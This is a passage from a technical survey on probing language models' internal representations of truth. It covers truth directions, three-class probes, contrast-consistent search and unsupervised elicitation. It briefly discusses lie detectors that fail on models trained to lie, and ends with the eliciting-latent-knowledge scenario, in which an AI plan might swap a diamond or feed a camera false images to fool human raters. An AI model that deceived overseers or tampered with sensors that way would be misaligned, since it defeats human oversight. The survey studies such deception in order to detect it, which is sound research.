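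Compliance may also help explain a result in *Did you lie?*. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on models led to lie by a prompt and on models trained to lie. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on the trained models. A model that lies because its prompt tells it to is also following an instruction, so a detector might pick up the instruction instead of the lie, and that cue may be missing in a model trained to lie.

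### One truth direction or several?

These failures may mean that networks have no general truth direction, and that each training set yields a direction that works only for statements like its own. Or a general direction may exist, but a probe trained on a narrow set of statements cannot isolate it from the other differences between that set's true and false statements.

Two studies from 2025 seem to favour the first reading. Ying and colleagues report that Azizian and colleagues found the truth directions for different tasks to be nearly at right angles. Poulis and colleagues report that Haller and colleagues, in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, corrupted the statements and found that truth probes were fragile.

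Right angles are weaker evidence than they seem, because activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in most others. Two probes can differ mainly in directions where the activations hardly vary, and still give almost the same scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine between two probes by how the activations vary. If w₁ and w₂ are the probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations (a table of how each pair of numbers varies together), then

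weighted cosine = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / (√(w₁ᵀΣw₁) × √(w₂ᵀΣw₂)).

The weighted cosine of two probes is the correlation between the scores they give to the test statements. Suppose an activation has just two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 100 and 1. Probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they point in roughly opposite directions. Their weighted cosine is 91/109, or about 0.83, so they mostly give high scores to the same statements.

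Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Much of this success follows from how the weighted cosine is defined. A dataset's own probe is almost perfect on it, so the probe's scores nearly match the true labels, and any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with them must also do well on that dataset. The result is a good reason not to infer separate truth directions from probes being at right angles, but it doesn't explain why probes transfer between some kinds of truth and not others.

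Ying and colleagues' main evidence for a general truth direction is that a probe trained on all their datasets together did about as well on each as the best probe trained on a single one. However, they note that this probe has 8,192 weights, so it might succeed by adding together several narrow directions, each of which works on its own kind of statement. They also repeatedly trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations and trained another. This produced five directions at right angles to one another, each of which worked well across all the domains, so "the truth direction" is at best one of several. After removing directions shared between domains, they still found some that worked in a single domain. Some of these might reflect patterns in how Gemini writes false statements. Causal experiments are needed to determine which of the directions the model uses.

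The joint probe also cannot track literal truth everywhere. It does well on the expectation-inverted statements only if it scores false statements above true ones whenever the model is pretending to be dishonest. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their probe to do the opposite, scoring the true answer higher even when the model has instructions to give the false one. The joint probe therefore tracks what counts as honest in the conversation while theirs tracks the facts, though each is general by its own standard.

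Ravfogel and colleagues' account of how truth directions arise gives some reason to expect a direction that works across topics, since a text that is right about cities is probably right about chemistry too. But to predict the next words, a network has to represent what kind of text it is processing, and a direction learned for this purpose might represent how reliable the source is. Reliability usually goes with truth, but not when a flat-earther says something true.

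A better test of generality is to leave whole kinds of statements out of the training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained probes on more than 40 datasets and were optimistic about how well they generalize. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on other tasks, while those trained on the broader data transferred robustly. Such training would also have to cover variation in context. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared truth directions for statements with and without added context, and found them roughly at right angles in early layers but closer together in the middle ones. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found good transfer between short conversations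 that end on a lie, but poor transfer to longer ones.

So far, the evidence for a general truth direction is strongest for short statements of well-known facts, in the middle layers of capable models. The direction can fail even on facts about cities if the statement takes some work to check. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which the model can check without counting. On similar statements with five cities, the probe's AUROC was 0.57. A probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82, so the activations contained information about whether the count was right, but the first probe's direction missed most of it.

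## Does the result depend on which classes the probe must separate?

The studies described so far used probes to separate two classes, usually true and false statements, and varied the statements in each class. Researchers also choose which classes to test. In the simplest example, two teams probed the same network, trained on the board game Othello, with different classes and came to different conclusions.

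In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The network never saw a board, yet the move it rated most likely was legal 99.99% of the time. To test whether it kept track of the board, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified 20% to 23% of squares, not much better than the 27% to 29% for probes of a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues took this as evidence that a network can learn the layout of the board from moves alone, an idea that *Revisiting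 the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) calls the Othello World Model Hypothesis. But they thought the representation was not linear.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the classes to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. They report these accuracies, from the worst layer to the best:

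| Probe | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62–75% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for the new classes. It explains that they suit the task because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it and which to the opponent, not on the discs' colour.

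A little algebra shows how the same activations can give both results. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let s be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc belongs to the player to move if c·s = 1. Suppose that

activation = c·s·m + everything else,

where m is the direction that separates "mine" from "yours". A black disc moves the activation along m on black's turns and the opposite way on white's. Over many positions these shifts cancel, so a linear probe for colour finds almost no difference between black and white. The polarity direction for negated statements disappears from a balanced training set for the same reason. A nonlinear probe can combine m with information about whose turn it is, and so recover the colour.

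The linear probes for colour may have learned little beyond which squares were empty. About 53% of squares were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time. Nanda and colleagues' best accuracy was 75%, and Li and colleagues' was just under 80%. The probes' failure was therefore good evidence that the network has no linear direction for black and white, but it was not evidence that the network failed to represent the discs.

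### A third class for statements

A truth probe with two classes has to treat every statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have no information either way. They call a statement true for a model if the model's knowledge gives it enough support, false if that knowledge gives its negation enough support, and neither if it does not give enough support to the statement or its negation. They built three datasets with all three classes:

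| Dataset | True | False | Neither | Example of "neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 | The city of Staakess is located in Marbate. |
| Medicines | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 | Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia. |
| Word meanings | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 | Kharter is not a synonym of a greging. |

About half of the statements in each class contain "not". For the third class, a program learned which letters tend to follow which in real names, and generated new names from these patterns. The researchers discarded any generated city or country name that they found in a geographical database or through a web search, and paired the remaining city and country names at random.

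Their probe uses the activations at every token, because they doubt that the final one always carries the information. To detect true statements, they train it in three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to separate true statements from all others, on the assumption that only a few tokens in each statement carry the signal.
2. Score every token in the true statements with this classifier. Label the highest-scoring tokens positive if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and label all other tokens negative.
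3. Train a new linear classifier on the individual tokens with these labels.

They do the same for "false" and "neither", and convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They then use a separate set of statements to calibrate the probe to output a set of labels that includes the right one at least 90% of the time on average. If the set contains exactly one label, that is the probe's answer. Otherwise the probe abstains.

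Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared this probe with several others on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two of the others, the difference-of-means probe and the two-direction probe from *Truth is Universal*, were trained only on true and false statements. The researchers calibrated these two as well and counted a statement as "neither" if its score did not clearly fit one class, so both probes could still detect the third class indirectly. But they confidently classified most statements about invented cities as true or false. The table shows the results for three of Google's models.

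| Model | Probe | Classified as true | Classified as false | Classified as neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | Difference of means | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | Two directions | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | Difference of means | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | Two directions | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| Gemma 7B, chat | Difference of means | 32% | 54% | 14% |
| Gemma 7B, chat | Two directions | 90% | 1% | 9% |

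On real cities, the same probes correctly classified 86% to 94% of the true statements and 85% to 94% of the false ones. On invented cities, the result depends on the type of probe and on whether the model has had chat training. This result can't reflect a view about the places, because the test includes both each statement and its negation. A probe that classifies 98% of them as true labels as true both the statement that Staakess is in Marbate and the statement that it isn't. A linear probe gives a score to any activation, and the training of these probes didn't determine how they would classify statements about invented cities.

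The three-class probe did much better than the difference-of-means probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured performance with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. Across the 16 models, their three-class probe scored 0.98 to 1.00 on cities, while the difference-of-means probe scored 0.60 to 0.80. The scores were 0.83 to 0.88 versus 0.48 to 0.60 on medicines, and 0.83 to 0.93 versus 0.36 to 0.42 on word meanings.

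The comparison favours the new probe. It was trained on examples of the third class, and its scores leave out the statements on which it abstained, whereas the two-class probes had their doubtful cases counted as "neither". When the researchers made the new probe classify every statement, it averaged 0.96, 0.79 and 0.87, so most of its advantage remained. An ordinary three-class probe that used only the last token also did much better than the two-class ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from adding the third class rather than from the elaborate training.

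### Are truth and falsehood opposites?

With three classes, a researcher can test whether the direction for "true" is the reverse of the direction for "false". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measured this by effective rank, which for two directions is 1 if they lie on one line and 2 if they are equally long and at right angles. The effective rank averaged 1.93 for their probe and 1.73 for the ordinary three-class probe. They conclude that networks do not encode truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

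The third class could produce this result on its own. Suppose that true and false statements really are opposites, with average activations a and −a, and that invented statements have the average b, at right angles to a. For simplicity, let the classes be equally large and use differences of means. The probe for "true" compares true statements with everything else, so its direction is

a − (−a + b)/2 = 1.5a − 0.5b.

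The probe for "false" has the direction

−a − (a + b)/2 = −1.5a − 0.5b.

Both directions point away from b because both probes must reject invented statements. If b is three times as long as a, the two directions are at right angles, even though truth and falsehood lie on a single line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's classifiers compute their directions differently but make the same comparison.

A two-class linear probe has the reverse problem of making truth and falsehood opposites by construction, since a low score for one is a high score for the other. The three-class results are good evidence that a single axis cannot separate all three classes, because invented statements often landed among the true or the false ones instead of between them. They are much weaker evidence about how truth relates to falsehood when the model recognises the names.

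### Ignorance or unfamiliar names?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use invented places to stand in for facts that a model has not learned. But both names in each of these statements are invented, whereas the true and false statements use only real names. A probe could therefore detect the third class by detecting unfamiliar names. This would not be hard, because the probe takes its signal from the end of the statement, where an invented name such as "Marbate" appears.

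In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They counted a basketball player, film, song or city as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they found directions that were active almost only for unknown names, including "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men". The same direction worked for all four types of name. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probe for the third class transferred to a fair extent from cities to medicines, and it could have done so by detecting unfamiliarity in both.

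Unfamiliarity is related to ignorance. Ferrando and colleagues' directions also responded to real names about which the model could recall nothing, and they were more active on song titles released after the models' training. But a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it. For example, it may have read a lot about Bissau without learning which country it is in. A model may also have good reason to reject a statement containing a name it has never seen. If it knows that Paris is in France, it should classify "Paris is in Marbate" as false, whereas a detector of unfamiliar names would put the statement in the third class. Testing the probe on such mixed statements, and on real cities that the model recognises but cannot match to a country, would help to show whether the probe detects ignorance or unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their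 invented statements need further validation, and suggest using facts that are newer than the model's training data.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) added statements from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". It counts these as neither true nor false of the real world, although the names are familiar, whereas Ying and colleagues had counted fiction as a kind of truth. So the right label for "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" depends on what the classes are meant to separate.

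Using 21 models, Dies and colleagues retrained a probe with either the invented or the fictional statements labelled as true, and measured the share of real truths that it had accepted before but now rejected. This share stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. They also gave the models prompts containing 100 invented or fictional statements and asked about a real truth. The typical model stopped accepting about half of the truths about cities that it had accepted without the added statements when those statements were invented, and about a quarter when they were fictional.

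The small changes in the probe are weak evidence that the network's representation of truth is stable. The network itself did not change, and the real truths kept their label throughout, so the retrained probe was still trained to accept them. The large changes in the answers are also hard to interpret. After a hundred statements about places that don't exist, a model may predict that the next statement is also nonsense, even if it still represents that statement as true.

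In a later paper, the third class stands for a state of mind. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, treat a model as believing the statements that the three-class probe classifies as true and as suspending belief about those in the third class. They then ask how well each belief holds up alongside everything that the model doesn't disbelieve. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then less secure. For a belief P, they define

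stability = (number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of statements x),

where x runs over all the other statements that the model believes or suspends belief about. They estimate Pr(P | x) by applying a probe to the sentence "Given x, P". The threshold t is the lowest probability of truth among the statements that the probe classifies as true.

In 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, stability was typically 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. When the researchers repeatedly challenged the models in conversation, less stable beliefs shifted more on average than more stable beliefs with similar probabilities in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and topic. This suggests that the measure captures something about how a model behaves. It is less clear that the third class amounts to suspended belief. Someone who suspends belief about whether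 Oslo is in Sweden has considered that possibility and not ruled it out, so it threatens their belief that Oslo is in Norway. A statement x about Staakess and Marbate does not compete with that belief, so a low Pr(P | x) may only mean that a strange name has disturbed the probe.

### When none of the answers is right

Schaffer's view of questions as multiple-choice helps explain what goes wrong with a two-class probe. The question "Is it Coke or Sprite?" presupposes that the drink is one of the two. Suppose the drink is iced tea, and Mikey can see that it isn't Sprite. If he accepts this presupposition, he will answer "Coke". Although he can rule out Sprite, he doesn't know that the drink is Coke rather than Sprite, because it isn't Coke. At most he knows Tweedt's conditional, that if it is Coke or Sprite, it is Coke.

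Likewise, when a two-class truth probe labels a statement true, this means at most that the statement is true if it is one of the true or false statements of the kind used in training. That condition holds for "The city of Paris is in France" but not for a statement about Staakess, and the score alone does not show whether it holds.

A question in a prompt can contain the same presupposition. A model that names a country when asked "Which country is Staakess in?" has not necessarily mistaken one place for another, since the question calls for a country. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave models a multiple-choice prompt that included options for statements that are neither true nor false, which helped some models more than others. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B chose these options for 71% of the statements about invented cities, and otherwise nearly always answered "false". The chat version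 of Llama 3.2 3B chose them for only 13%, and answered "false" for 84%.

Llama seems to have rejected unfamiliar statements whether or not they were negated. Answering "false" can be reasonable when a statement places an unfamiliar city in a particular country. If there are 200 countries, the chance that the statement is true is roughly 1 in 200. By Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's definition, a model that assigned this probability would count the statement as false, rather than as neither true nor false, unless the threshold for falsehood was above 99.5%. However, the same model should then accept the negation. Half of the statements were negations, and Llama answered "true" for only 4% of them.

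Philosophers also disagree about the correct answer. Bertrand Russell held that "The present King of France is bald" is false because France has no king. P. F. Strawson replied that the sentence presupposes a king and is neither true nor false without one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's labels match Strawson's view. On Russell's view, "Staakess is located in Marbate" would be false, and its negation would be true if the negation means only that no such city exists in such a country. A probe that gave these answers would be marked wrong on every statement in the third class, even though it had made no mistake about the world.

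Adding a third class also means assuming that any statement that is neither true nor false resembles the examples of "neither". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad intend the class to include contested and underspecified claims, but their examples are all about invented things. In Dies and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the truths that models stopped accepting included "A violin is a string" and a statement placing Lima in the United States, which is true of the city in Ohio but not of the capital of Peru. These statements contain familiar names and are doubtful for other reasons, so a probe that has learned to recognise invented names like "Marbate" may have no more basis for classifying them than a two-class probe has for classifying statements about Staakess.

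## Can a model's knowledge be found from pairs of opposite answers without labels?

Every truth probe described so far learned from statements labelled as true, false or neither. This limits them to questions people can answer, and they may also learn mistakes in the labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to train a probe without labels. The answer to a clear yes-or-no question can't be both "Yes" and "No", so a feature that represents truth should take opposite values for the two answers. Burns and colleagues expected few other features to do this.

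### Contrast-consistent search

The method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, has four steps:

1. Write out each question with both answers. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair.
2. Run both versions through the network and record the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the Yes versions from each Yes version, and do the same for the No versions. Otherwise a probe could tell the two apart by the last word alone.
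4. Train a linear probe to give each version a probability of being true, so that the two probabilities in a pair add up to 1 and neither is close to a half.

If p⁺ is the probability for the Yes version and p⁻ the probability for the No version, training minimises the average over all pairs of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term measures consistency and is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that gave every version 0.5 would also make this term 0. The second term, which measures confidence, prevents this because it is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0.

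For example, if a probe gives the Yes version of the question about cats 0.9 and the No version 0.2, the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05. If it gives both versions 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.5² = 0.25. If it gives both 0.1, rating both answers as probably false, the loss is 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65. To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. In the first case the average is 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

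A probe that gave the two versions 0.2 and 0.9 instead would also have a loss of 0.05, so the loss does not show which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so they used labels for this one choice. They suggest that conjunctions could replace the labels in principle, presumably because "A and B" is true less often than A or B alone.

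They tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The table gives the average for five language models from 2019 to 2021.

| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 62.8% |
| The model's own answers, with the threshold moved so that each answer comes up half the time | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| A probe trained with labels | 83.7% |

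CCS scored four points higher than the adjusted answers on average, but its results ranged from 13 points higher for T5 to two points lower for RoBERTa.

In another test, the prompt began with other questions and wrong answers to them. For one model, UnifiedQA, this reduced the accuracy of the adjusted answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS can apparently recover information that is missing from the model's answers. However, the wrong answers hardly affected most of the models, and starting the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect, so the unusual prompt may just have confused UnifiedQA. CCS also did well only with activations from the part of the network that processes the question. With activations from the part that generates the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

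### Any labelling can have zero loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not single out knowledge. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 if the question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise. Now take a probe that outputs h for the Yes version and 1 − h for the No version. Its two terms are

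consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0,

confidence: [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.

The loss is therefore zero, its lowest possible value, and the probe's answer to each question is h. "Are cats mammals?" has three words, so the word-counting probe assigns probability 1 to "No", and the loss does not penalise this wrong answer. 600 questions have 2⁶⁰⁰ such labellings, only one of which is correct for every question.

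A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, but a second theorem covers the probabilities in between. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on those questions reverses the probe's answers to them. The loss stays the same, provided that the confidence term treats probabilities near 1 like those near 0.

A contrast pair specifies which two answers a probe must tell apart, but not which difference between them it should use. Describing the knowledge in Schaffer's form, "p rather than q", would not help, because the pair already specifies both p and q.

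One reply is that a linear probe can't express most of these labellings, because it can use only what the network represents along some direction. A network is unlikely to have a direction for whether a question has an even number of words. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not show that a linear probe could express every labelling or learn it in training. The reply is weaker for small training sets, because a probe can fit almost any labelling of them, but such a fit would not carry over to new questions. Whether CCS finds truth in practice therefore depends on which features the network represents, and how strongly.

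### Bananas, sheds and Alice

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They wrote two versions of each prompt, one stating that the review was "positive" and the other that it was "negative". They added the word "Banana" to the end of both versions for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. They then trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. The probes' accuracy at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of them distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Probes trained with labels still worked, so the activations contained information about whether the review was positive.

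In a more natural version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The CCS probes now predicted Alice's opinion accurately but not whether the review was positive.

It may seem odd that CCS can find "Banana" at all. Both versions of a pair contain the word, so a probe that simply detected it would give them the same score and have a high loss. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a network may also represent combinations of features. In a simplified version of their account, let a be 1 for the "positive" version and −1 for the "negative" one, let t be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and let w be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Suppose that

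activation = a·l + w·b + a·t·g + a·w·x + everything else.

The direction l represents the answer, b the random word, and g whether the answer is right for the review. The direction x represents the combination of answer and random word. If t and w are balanced and unrelated, subtracting the group averages removes a·l. The difference between the two activations in a pair is then

2(t·g + w·x).

Although the word itself cancels, its combination with the answer remains. The two versions have opposite values along x, as they do along g, so a probe can be consistent using either direction, and training tends to favour the longer of the two.

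It isn't obvious why a network would represent whether "positive" occurs with "Banana". The Alice case is easier to explain, because a·w is 1 exactly when the answer repeats the word that gives her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might detect only this repetition, so the result doesn't show that the network represents what Alice thinks.

A third experiment avoided the repetition. The model had to choose the topic of a text, and the prompt explained that Alice was an anti-capitalist who always answered wrongly when the topic was a company. The prompt never stated her answer to the question being tested. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. This is better evidence that CCS can pick up a character's answers, but Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result in three other models. They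 also found that few probes on Mistral 7B tracked Alice's stated opinion, although accuracy on the reviews still fell to 56%. In a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues found a clear effect only when Alice repeated her opinion several times. CCS is thus much more easily distracted in some models than in others.

### Do the pairs or the loss find the truth?

Burns and colleagues also tried a method that does not use the loss. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which data varies most. They applied it to the differences between the two activations in each pair and used the sign of the result as the answer. Its mean accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues cite an analysis by Emmons, who concluded from these similar accuracies that the contrast pairs account for almost all of the performance. The two versions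 of a question have nearly the same text, so subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what is unrelated to the answer. Farquhar and colleagues also found that PCA and CCS agreed on individual questions more often than their accuracies alone would predict.

However, PCA on contrast pairs does reward consistency. Let X and Y be the scores of the two versions along some direction. Both average 0 after normalisation, so, writing E for the average over all pairs,

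variance of (X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from 0, which is a form of confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which is a form of consistency. PCA therefore uses consistency too, so its similar accuracy to CCS doesn't show that consistency is useless.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested the two terms of the CCS loss separately. On five datasets where CCS scored 87% to 100% with Llama 2 7B, training with the confidence term alone gave 81% to 100%, and the consistency term alone gave only 60% to 70%. Consistency is easy to achieve in a direction where the activations hardly vary, because every probability is then close to a half and each pair adds up to about 1. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions where the activations vary more.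 Schouten and Bloem conclude that a probe should look for consistency relative to this variation.

They also found cases where the choice of method matters. With activations from the full stop at the end of statements about cities, PCA scored 51% and CCS scored 98%. The direction with the second most variation scored 97%, so PCA had found the truth direction but ranked it second. The pairs narrowed the search to a few directions but did not determine which one to use.

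COPA, a dataset of questions about cause and effect, shows that distractors can occur without anyone adding them. In one item, a man cuts in front of the narrator in a long line, and the narrator either confronts him or smiles at him. Confronting him is the more plausible answer, but the two answers also differ in how pleasant they are. Schouten and Bloem found that the most consistent direction mainly tracked pleasantness. Their second direction identified the plausible answer 70% of the time, compared with 68% for the best of 30 CCS probes. Because the pairs contrast both plausibility and pleasantness, a loss that treats the two features alike cannot single out the one the researcher wants.

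### Removing or listing the distractors

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distractors before training. They averaged the two activations in each pair, which leaves w·b in the simplified version, and grouped similar pairs. They then subtracted the averages within each group instead of across the whole dataset. In the "Banana" group, w is always 1, so x is part of the average. Subtracting the average removes x and leaves only the difference in truth. The table shows the accuracy on film reviews for Mistral 7B.

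| Method | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with groups | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA with groups | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| A probe trained with labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The repair would fail if all the reviews in a group were positive, because t would be 1 throughout the group and subtracting the average would remove truth along with the distractor.

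Grouping also made no difference when the researchers changed the instructions. On a set of claims that included common misconceptions, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with one describing a Professor Smith who answers carefully and avoids myths. With grouping, the scores were 0.65 and 0.76. Much of the improvement remained when the prompt kept the instructions but left out the professor. The probe trained with labels scored 0.81 with every prompt, so the information was always there, and the instructions apparently affected how easy it was to find without labels. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate what the model knows from what a character it is simulating knows.

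Another response is to accept the distractors and list them. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns suggested that only a few features will pass the consistency test, so researchers can examine each one to find the model's knowledge. If so, a few questions with known answers might be enough to choose between the candidates, provided the candidates give different answers to them. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that so few features will pass. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs could pass the test.

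Stricter tests of consistency reduce the number of candidates, but not to one. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) apply CCS to a statement and its opposite, each with both "Yes" and "No". They measure contradiction by

p(statement, Yes) × p(opposite, Yes) + p(statement, No) × p(opposite, No).

If the probe gives both Yes versions about 0.9 and both No versions about 0.1, the result is 0.82, which shows that it rates both a statement and its opposite as likely true. With m statements and their negations, there are 4ᵐ ways to label the 2m sentences. In 2ᵐ of these, each statement and its negation get opposite labels. If Alice is consistent, her opinions would be one of these 2ᵐ labellings.

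Sadiekh and colleagues used pairs of harmful and harmless statements, and as a control they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Scores got worse in the models that had done well, so the probes on those models probably depended on the meaning of the negation. But a probe that detected harmfulness instead of truth could show the same pattern.

### Labels that predict one another

Newer methods look for consistency across a whole set of questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, let a model label a dataset for itself and choose the labels that score highest on

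α × Σ log P(label of i | item i and all the other labelled items) − number of contradictions.

The first part of the score is high when the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that all the labels follow one concept. The constant α sets the weight of this part relative to contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The search starts by labelling a few items at random, then repeatedly picks an item, gives it the label the model predicts, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early on, sometimes keeps changes that lower the score.

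Models trained on these labels did about as well as models trained on correct labels, both on questions about common misconceptions and on solutions to school mathematics problems. The method also reached about 80% when judging which of two blog posts a man had written, compared with 60% for people. But it did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentions the sun. This rule is as consistent as any other way of labelling the poems, but the model doesn't associate mentioning the sun with good poetry.

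*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that such methods succeed when the model's initial probabilities closely approximate how the data arose, so the missing supervision comes from the model's earlier training. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) improves the search by repeatedly redrawing each answer given the others, in shuffled order. Its method clearly outperforms Wen and colleagues' when both can fit the same amount of text in the prompt. A better search finds labels that agree more closely with one another and with the model's probabilities, but they may still be false.

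Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA and a relative of Wen and colleagues' method that needs less compute on harder datasets. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Another test asked whether statements by politicians and others, taken from a fact-checking website, were correct. Nearly every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts. The exception, which combined many PCA directions, was not reliable on the other tests.

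They also varied the share of correct examples in the training set. Step 3 of CCS assumes a mixture, because if "Yes" were always the right answer, subtracting the averages would remove the difference between true and false answers. As expected, CCS and PCA did worse when all the mathematics solutions in the training set were correct. But when all of them were wrong, both methods did about as well as with a balanced set or better, which this reasoning does not explain. In a test on computer commands, at least 99% of the training examples were safe, and no method trained only on unlabelled commands had an AUROC above 0.75 for telling safe commands from malicious ones.

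Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the correct labels. A researcher who uses such a method because nobody knows the answers might not notice that it has found political leaning instead of truth.

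## Can we elicit what a model knows when nobody can check the answer?

Latent knowledge is information that a model has and uses internally but does not reliably state. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it may be hard to bring out, using a story about an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system is a predictor, a network that takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system tests many plans on the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false image, so that the video would still look fine.

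The predictor has to take the tampering into account to predict what the camera will show afterward. Christiano and colleagues count this as knowing about the tampering, at least for plain facts such as whether the diamond is in the room. They want to add a reporter, a component that answers questions about the diamond using the predictor's activations. The obvious way to train it is on cases that people can label confidently, in the hope that it also answers correctly in cases they can't judge.

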